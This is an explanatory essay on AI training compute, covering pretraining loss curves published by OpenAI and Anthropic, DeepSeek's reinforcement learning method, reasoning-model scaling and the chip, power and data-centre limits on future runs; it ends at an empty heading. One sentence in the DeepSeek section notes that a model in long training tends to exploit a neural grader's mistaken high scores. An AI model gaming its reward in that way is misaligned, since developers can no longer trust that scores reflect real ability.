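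*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 per cent. After that, the loss barely moved for years. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

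The next table lists the losses alongside capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On Epoch AI's original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The figures appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
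|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | not published |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The losses are so close that OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model (the network produced by pretraining) or a closely related one.

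GPT-4.5's lower loss shows that a larger pretraining run still worked in early 2025, so the scaling laws had not simply failed. But the model scored 12 points below o3. Pretraining had become the worse use of additional compute, at least for the abilities these benchmarks measure.

### Learning from checkable answers

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 but published little about its training. DeepSeek described its own method in detail when it released R1 four months later. It started with the base model of V3 and trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by repeating four steps:

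1. Choose a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths question with a known result or a coding task with tests.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts, each with its reasoning followed by a final answer.
3. Give an attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (A further reward encourages the required format.)
4. Adjust the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

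The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Training therefore requires problems that the model solves only some of the time, and a developer needs harder ones as the model improves.

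DeepSeek graded only the answers and the format, not the reasoning. It also avoided using another neural network to do the grading, because a model in a long training run tends to find answers that such a network wrongly scores highly. Two further rules limit how much the model can change in one update and how far it can drift from a reference copy.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American secondary-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, according to the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without any instruction to write at length, because longer reasoning more often led to the right answer. It learned to check its work and try another approach when one failed. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek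 trained the released R1 partly on readable examples.

This kind of reinforcement learning gets very little information from each FLOP. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and reinforcement learning with a reference copy takes about 10 FLOP per parameter per token. Sixteen attempts of 10,000 tokens each therefore take 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and give the model 16 right-or-wrong marks. The same compute would cover about 270,000 tokens of pretraining, where the model is shown the correct answer for every token. The marks are worth the compute because they reward the model for solving a problem, while pretraining rewards it for predicting what someone would write about the problem.

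Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training improved results on some benchmarks by about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That would put it in the same range as the transformer, whose estimated gain was 7.2 times. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of reasoning models, since they also use more compute for every answer, which the user has to pay for.

Reasoning training also depended on the earlier growth in compute. If a base model never solves a problem in 16 attempts, there is no correct answer to reward. The method therefore gave compute a new use only after pretraining had produced models that were right some of the time. It might well have failed on a model as weak as GPT-2.

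### A ceiling for each model

Developers could not plan large reinforcement learning runs the way they planned pretraining until they knew how the returns changed with compute. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied this in "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs", published in October 2025. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve maths problems. They measured the share of held-out problems each model solved and fitted an S-shaped curve:

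*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling it approaches, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. For example, a model might start at 30 per cent, with a ceiling of 60 per cent, a *C*mid of 1,000 GPU-hours and a *B* of 1.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 32.7% |
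| 1,000 | 45.0% |
| 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 100,000 | 59.7% |

The third tenfold increase adds only 2.4 points. A pretraining curve also flattens, but it approaches its floor much more slowly, so another tenfold increase usually still brings some improvement.

Many of the usual design choices changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling. In one comparison, using 32-bit precision in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Small rounding differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model on them had been corrupting the updates. Some recipes that led early on had lower ceilings, so a short test could pick the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues used the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run with their best recipe to predict the rest.

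That run was small by the standards of leading developers, and its tasks were narrow. The ceiling also depends on the base model, the problems and the training recipe. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model with about a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute as the smaller one used. This is one reason for developers to return to pretraining, because a better base model improves more in the next round of reinforcement learning.

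### The growing share of reinforcement learning

At first, reinforcement learning added little to training compute. DeepSeek reported 147,000 chip-hours for R1, including R1-Zero, which is about 5 per cent of the roughly 2.8 million for V3. Six months after R1, xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pretraining.

Reinforcement learning compute can grow much faster than total training compute only while its share of the total is small. If it rises from 5 per cent of pretraining compute to 100 per cent, it grows 20-fold while the total less than doubles. Another 20-fold increase would multiply the total by more than ten. Part of the rapid progress in 2024 and 2025 was probably a one-time gain from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining.

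A more recent example is Reflection's Beam model, whose pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a GB300 chip reaches 40 per cent of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers, that is roughly 0.9 million chip-hours. The reinforcement learning ran on 10,500 of these chips for four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours, so it may have taken nearly eight times as much chip time as pretraining. The ratio in FLOP is probably much lower, because generating text one token at a time leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. At 4 per cent of peak speed, for example, reinforcement learning would have used only three-quarters as many FLOP as pretraining.

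The largest developers publish less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Pretraining and reinforcement learning together therefore used less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in those models. Anthropic has not made public how it divided the compute between the two stages.

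### Spending compute on answers

Reasoning models also gave developers a reason to use more compute after training. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 20 times as much compute as one with 500 tokens. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the length of reasoning models' answers to benchmark questions was growing about fivefold a year, compared with 2.2-fold for other models.

In early reasoning models, training limited how much of this extra compute was useful. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrote at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per problem during training. Longer reasoning would improve its results only up to about that length. Tillman thinks o1 and R1 behaved this way. Some newer models keep improving far beyond the lengths used in their training. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation and dates it to roughly the year before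 November 2026.

Tillman uses a ceiling and a slope to measure how much a model gains from using more compute on a task than it did in training. Tillman sets the training limit so that 99 per cent of training compute went to tasks that used less than the limit, which stops a few unusual tasks from distorting the result. If a model improves until it uses 20 times this limit, its ceiling is 20. The slope compares the model's gains beyond the limit with the gains that the earlier trend predicted. A slope of 0.5 means that the model gains half as much as expected, and a slope of zero means that it gains nothing. Tillman expects the ceiling to be higher in fields such as mathematics and computer security, where a model can check whether it is making progress.

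With high extrapolation, a developer can train on short tasks and still spend large amounts of compute on a single hard task later. This makes compute more valuable without making the training run larger. Training compute also increasingly understates the total compute that the best systems use.

Researchers disagree about how much of the recent progress came from spending more per answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that much of the improvement on advanced benchmarks required models that cost more to run, although the price of a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues for the claim in its title. Both can be right if the top score costs more to reach each year while the previous year's top score becomes cheap to match.

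### Did reinforcement learning make up for pretraining?

Progress on many benchmarks sped up during the years when OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on each of four measures of capability, then scored the curves on how well they predicted later models. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

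On three of the four measures, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. Reinforcement learning, longer answers and visible reasoning arrived within a few months of each other, so the data cannot separate their effects.

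The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, a test called WeirdML, showed none. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect. Progress sped up where developers could supply automatic rewards, and there is less evidence that it did elsewhere.

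OpenAI thus had a new and productive use for compute about 18 months after GPT-4. This shows that developers can still make good use of more compute when one method stalls. But it is only one case, and the field had far more researchers and money than in the years before the transformer.

### The drop in 2026

Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 48 per cent. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics. Those models had also gone through more reinforcement learning, so the lower loss may not fully explain the results.

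METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the change of pace by fitting two connected straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's released models (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken six and a half years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range for the acceleration as four- to tenfold.

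Nearly all of the improvement in the first three years came in a single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the factor of seven depends on treating those years as one steady decline. The pace since February is dozens of times as fast as in the flat stretch after GPT-4, but only about three times as fast as over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, when the loss fell by about 0.05 to 0.06 a year. The second line also covers less than a year, so its slope depends on a few releases.

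METR did not find a matching acceleration in capability scores. In 2024 and 2025, reinforcement learning raised the scores without lowering the loss. If pretraining then produced a larger share of the gains, scores could keep rising at a similar rate while the loss fell much faster. But a weaker link between loss on OpenAI's code and general ability would produce the same pattern.

### Anthropic's curve

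Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own models' losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In the paper, he argues against using loss as the sole basis for limits on AI development.

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
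|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
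| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Here too, reinforcement learning raised scores without changing the loss, as the two Sonnet models show. The internal model from August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

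Anthropic's loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's of 0.732 don't show which model predicts text better, because each company uses its own test data and units. Suppose a model's total loss on a 400-character passage is 80. If its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides the passage into 100 tokens, the loss is 0.8 per token. With a tokenizer that produces 125 tokens, it is 0.64 per token, and measured by character it is 0.2, although the predictions are equally good in all three cases. The test data also affects the loss, since code is more predictable than most prose. The shapes of the two curves are easier to compare than their heights.

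Anthropic's progress accelerated less than OpenAI's, although 机器之心 describes its curve as much steeper in 2026. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year. Between Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, and the internal model from November, it fell by 0.043 a year, about 2.4 times as fast. Without the unreleased models, the acceleration would be smaller still. OpenAI's sharp bend is therefore partly specific to OpenAI or to its test.

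### Larger runs, or better ones?

The simplest explanation for the drop is that OpenAI trained much larger base models after concentrating on reinforcement learning. Between GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell from 0.876 to 0.761. The table gives rough estimates of the increase in compute needed for that drop if loss follows a simple power law, under three assumptions about its slope. The first uses Kaplan's 2020 result that ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11 per cent. The other two use the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, each with one of Epoch AI's two conflicting estimates of GPT-4.5's compute.

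| Assumption about the slope | Increase in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's 2020 rule | 17-fold |
| GPT-4.5 used 3.2 times as much compute as GPT-4 | about 70-fold |
| GPT-4.5 used 10.5 times as much compute as GPT-4 | about 6,000-fold |

At the usual 4.5-fold a year, training compute would have grown about 14-fold over those 21 months. Larger runs alone would nearly explain the drop under Kaplan's rule but would fall well short under the other two. All three figures are uncertain because Kaplan measured loss on web text and GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is a rounded number. A power law that includes an unavoidable loss would also require more compute for the same drop.

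Anthropic's disclosure also suggests that model size doesn't explain all of the improvement. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent improvement. The strongest models may be exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov also suspects that both companies keep pretraining existing models between releases. If so, several points on each curve may come from one long run, and the loss would fall from release to release without any new base model.

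Accumulated research could add to the effect of size. Suppose pretraining methods improved threefold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, but OpenAI kept building on an old base model. The loss would stay flat until the next base model, which would include all the improvements at once. Over the same 21 months, they would amount to a factor of about 7. Combined with 14-fold growth in compute, this gives nearly a hundredfold increase in effective compute, enough for the first two rows of the table. The loss could therefore drop suddenly even if research had continued at its usual pace.

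Gains at other companies look compatible with this. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic's account of its own methods, estimates that, compared with Moonshot's Kimi K2, pretraining was 2.5 times as efficient for Kimi K3 and 3.3 times as efficient for Meta's Muse Spark. Nesov guesses that Anthropic gained about threefold from new methods in 2026. These figures aren't controlled measurements, but they suggest one ordinary year's progress more than a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer. Magic's claim of a more than tenfold gain in its own training would be harder to explain as ordinary progress.

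### Data, AI researchers and the test itself

Better data could lower the loss without any change in architecture or optimiser. OpenAI's test consists of code, so a model that sees more code in training should do better on it, even if it predicts other text no better than before. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work behind pretraining gains. Growing demand for coding agents gave developers a strong reason to increase that share. A larger share of code would also explain a loss that fell faster than general capability rose.

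AI systems may have sped up the research, and Pachocki expects them to help with further advances in training. But they are unlikely to be the main cause of the first part of the drop, because a model released in February 2026 depends mostly on research from 2025 or earlier. Developers have to test a method and then complete a long training run before releasing a model that uses it. AI assistance is a more plausible main cause of the improvements in late 2026. Even then, a rising share of AI-written code would not show how much later the same methods would have arrived without AI assistance.

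Finally, the bend could be partly an artefact, a possibility the philosopher Toby Ord has raised about the shape of OpenAI's graph. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out text. A small sample affects comparisons between models less than absolute losses, because every model is tested on the same passages and an unusually hard one raises all their losses. The greater danger is that the sample represents a narrow kind of text, on which some change in the training data had an unusually large effect.

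A change of tokenizer may also have hidden earlier progress. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o used one of about 200,000. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph does not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually encodes the same text in fewer tokens, which raises the average loss per token. If the test code took 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model with GPT-4's predictions would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a clear improvement. The tokenizer change could explain only the small drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, not the flat losses after it.

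Training schedules can shift the figures too. According to 机器之心, Kaplan points out that changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining can raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse after reinforcement learning. A company that changed its schedule in 2026 for unrelated reasons could see its loss rise or fall.

An artefact probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, on different data. Larger runs combined with delayed improvements in method and data explain the evidence with the fewest new assumptions. This is a judgement about plausibility, because no company has published the numbers needed to test it.

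### Plotting loss against compute

Raschka asks for the same graph with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the old and new base models lay on one curve, larger runs would explain the drop. If the new models lay below the old curve and needed the same fraction of the old compute at every size, better methods or data would have given them a constant gain. If the gap widened with compute, that would point to an advance that depends on scale, which would matter much more for the value of future runs. The graph should show each base model once, with all the compute from continued pretraining and the date its training began, so that repeated releases and delays don't look like changes in the pace of research.

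To separate the effects of methods and data, a developer would have to train old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data at several model sizes. Testing existing models on other fixed texts, such as prose and code from outside the company, would take far less compute. Reporting the loss per character would remove the effect of the tokenizer. If the bend appeared only on OpenAI's code, a change in the training mix would be the likely cause.

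The role of AI in research would be harder to establish, because that would require a dated record of which improvements each company adopted, who or what proposed them, and how much compute each one saved. McCandlish's upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is a start, but it does not give the compute of any particular model, so it is not enough to plot even one point on the graph.

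## How far can compute grow with present methods?

If the largest training runs kept growing 4.8-fold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would pass 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2027 and 10³⁰ in 2030. Companies can buy the chips and electricity for much of that growth, though they have to wait for construction. Spending more does less to reduce communication delays inside a very large run or to relieve a shortage of useful training data. Hardware limits will probably slow the growth before 2030 without ending it. The data limits are harder to estimate because they depend on methods that researchers have tested only at small scale.

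### Chips

The AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total had tripled in a year. But the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, as Epoch AI found in October 2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

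Frontier training compute has grown almost twice as fast. Suppose one run uses 5 per cent of the available capacity and later runs take equally long. Their share then grows by a factor of 4.8 ÷ 2.5, or 1.92, every year, and reaches 100 per cent after

ln(100 ÷ 5) ÷ ln(1.92) ≈ 4.6 years

| Years from the start | Share of world capacity in one run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 35% |
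| 4 | 68% |
| 4.6 | 100% |

A single developer would run short of compute much sooner, because no company controls all the chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute for research, serving customers and training combined. In the example, a single training run would need 15 per cent of the world's AI compute after 1.7 years.

The calculation assumes that all of the growth comes from chips, but so far about a third of it has come from longer runs. Epoch AI gives two figures for the yearly growth in the computing power behind frontier runs, 2.4-fold and 3.2-fold. At the lower rate, a run's share of world capacity would hardly change, and at the higher rate it would take about twelve years to rise from 5 to 100 per cent. The 4.6-year period therefore starts only when runs stop getting longer and developers still try to keep up the old growth rate.

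Training and serving customers compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an informal estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. A company that moves chips from serving customers to training may lose revenue that would have paid for the next cluster.

Chipmakers can expand the supply of AI chips, but not quickly. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to processors, not the processors themselves. Output can still jump when production of a new chip ramps up. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's Google TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

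Eventually chip factories will also run short of capacity. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guessed that AI chips took up about 15 per cent of that capacity at the time. AI's share could therefore double fewer than three times before further growth depended on new factories.

### Electric power

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require about 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States drew a little over 20 gigawatts on average at the time. The estimate was based on Llama 3.1 405B, which needed about 27 megawatts to train, or 1,700 watts for each of 16,000 H100s, including cooling and other equipment. The larger run would use about 5,000 times as much compute. However, the study assumed that by 2030 chips would be four times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit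 arithmetic would double the efficiency again and that runs would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would require about 200 times as much power as Llama.

Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since then. The two records are therefore growing 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold a year. If they are comparable, computing power per watt is growing about 1.4-fold a year, faster than the 1.28-fold that the 2024 study assumed for chips.

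In November 2026 the largest site was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI had projected that it would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that many H100s could complete a training run of 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a similar figure, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in early 2028, enough for 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. Growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion over 18 months would be only 2.2-fold a year, well below the recent pace. Companies may still announce larger sites for 2028, but they have little time left to build them.

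Power is expensive, but it costs less than the chips it runs. In 2024, Epoch AI expected that by 2030 powering a cluster would cost about 40 per cent as much as its chips. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years. Expanding the grid is slower, since new transmission lines take about ten years and new power plants recently waited an average of five years for a connection. Developers in a hurry therefore have good reason to generate electricity on site or spread a training run over several regions.

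### Finance and lead times

Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. In June, Epoch AI projected that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to use savings or raise outside money. Epoch AI's August case study of Anthropic nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of the year.

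The leading developers have so far been able to grow faster than the industry because others owned most of the chips. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent of world compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent in five.

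After that, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if the world's spending on AI hardware more than doubled every year, even as chips get cheaper. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to exceed $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Construction time may slow the growth of compute even when investors are willing to fund it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will want to see the returns on one expansion before they pay for the next, and that each expansion takes longer than the last.

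| What the developer has to do | Typical investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in investment adds about a year of delay. On that assumption, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

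OpenAI's spending has not slowed yet. The forecast started from growth of 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. xAI also built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, far faster than the table suggests. These examples weaken the forecast for data centres, but less for chip factories, which nobody has built that quickly.

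### The best length for a run

Frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer every year since 2020. They can't do so for much longer, because waiting has a benefit. A developer that wants a model ready on a certain date can start early with today's chips and algorithms, or start late with better ones. Let *T* be the length of the run in years and *g* the rate at which chips and algorithms together improve. The effective compute by the release date is then proportional to

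*T* × e^(−*gT*)

which is highest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and the computing power per dollar 1.35-fold. This gives *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. They would reach a full year around 2029.

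The best length for a training run depends heavily on algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would be 4.6 months, and if algorithms stopped improving, it would be more than three years. A period of breakthroughs therefore gives developers a reason to keep runs short. These estimates assume that a run keeps the chips and methods it began with. Epoch AI believes that developers could add new chips partway through with some engineering work, which would make long runs more attractive.

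Construction can't remove the limit on run length, but more chips can make up for it. Without longer runs, compute would grow 2.8-fold a year if run length accounts for a third of total growth, or 3.4-fold if the 4.8-fold total is divided by the 1.4-fold growth in run length. Redwood Research forecast about 3.5-fold by multiplying growth in spending (2.6-fold) by the improvement in price (1.35-fold). "Slowdown After 2028" gets 3.55-fold by comparing the cluster that trained GPT-4 with the one in Abilene. All of these rates exceed the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales, so they too require each run to take a larger share of the world's capacity.

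### The 2024 forecast so far

Epoch AI concluded in a 2024 study that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to become the tightest constraint, followed by chips.

Chip supply and power capacity have both grown faster than the forecast required. The study calculated that the forecast training run would use almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, the total would need to be about 100 million. The total was 20 million at the end of 2025, and if it grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in autumn 2027. For power, the study's central estimate was that the best-resourced company could assemble 8 gigawatts for one run by 2030. OpenAI now expects its total capacity to exceed 10 gigawatts in 2027, although it will need much of that to serve customers.

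It is less clear whether training runs have kept up. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was almost exactly on course, since fourfold annual growth from there would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029. But there is no public estimate for a larger run, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The study covered what would be physically possible, not whether developers would want to train at that scale.

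The target could still be met if growth slows. A three-month run on a site the size of Colossus 2 could use 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026. If compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, the equivalent run at the end of 2030 would use 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and a longer run could pass 2 × 10²⁹.

### Communication delays

A run that large may need more chips than present methods can use efficiently. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated the scale at which efficiency starts to fall. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiply-add operations, but the chip has to move only 3*n*² numbers, two matrices in and one out. The chip therefore does more arithmetic for each number it moves when the matrices are larger. An H100 can perform about 299 multiply-adds in 8-bit arithmetic in the time it takes to move one byte from memory, so it stays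 busy only if *n* is at least about 900. Dividing a model among more chips cuts the matrices into smaller pieces, and at some point every chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The links between servers are slower than a chip's own memory, so they usually limit efficiency first.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100s and searched for the best way to divide each run among the chips. Utilisation fell below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for ordinary models and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. Developers could still do larger runs, but less efficiently. When the connections between chips are the bottleneck, ten times as many chips would train about five times as fast.

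Eventually extra chips stop helping, because some calculations have to happen in order. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, each layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. A model with 100 layers then needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per training step, so a three-month run has time for at most about 2.2 billion steps. With batches of 4 million tokens, the model can train on up to 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The rule *C* ≈ 6*ND* then puts the largest possible three-month run at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, however many chips are used.

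Doubling the batch doubles the number of tokens that fit into three months, and so doubles the size of the best model. Together these raise the compute limit fourfold. Halving either the number of layers or the delay has the same effect. The next table shows how various changes would affect the size at which utilisation drops for an ordinary model.

| Change | Utilisation drops at |
|---|---|
| None (H100 servers in 2024) | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
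| Delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Links between servers as fast as those inside them | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batches that grow much faster with compute | 3 × 10³³ |

The last row depends on the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches speed up training little further. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed it grows as *C*^(1/6), based on a theoretical argument. DeepSeek had reported growth closer to *C*^(1/3), but many of its models were trained on more text than Chinchilla's recipe calls for, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the higher limit this implies rather optimistic. They found little research on how the critical batch size grows or on how much a model loses by having fewer layers.

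Kaplan's early comparison of networks with 6 and 48 layers suggests that using fewer layers may worsen performance only slightly. The difference was 3 per cent, which a developer could make up with about 1.8 times as much compute, according to Kaplan's scaling rule. Using an eighth as many layers would raise the limit on compute 64-fold. However, the comparison used small models, and much larger ones may need the extra layers.

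No training run has reached these sizes, so the estimates are untested. Some of the assumptions are optimistic. The model leaves out chip failures, for example, but at the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1, a job on a million chips would stop about every three minutes. However, newer hardware has already relaxed one constraint. Racks at the Abilene site connect 72 chips with fast links, while the H100 servers in the simulation connect eight. Utilisation will therefore probably stay high in runs somewhat larger than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training compute would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027 if it grew 4.8-fold a year from Grok 4.

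### Training across distant sites

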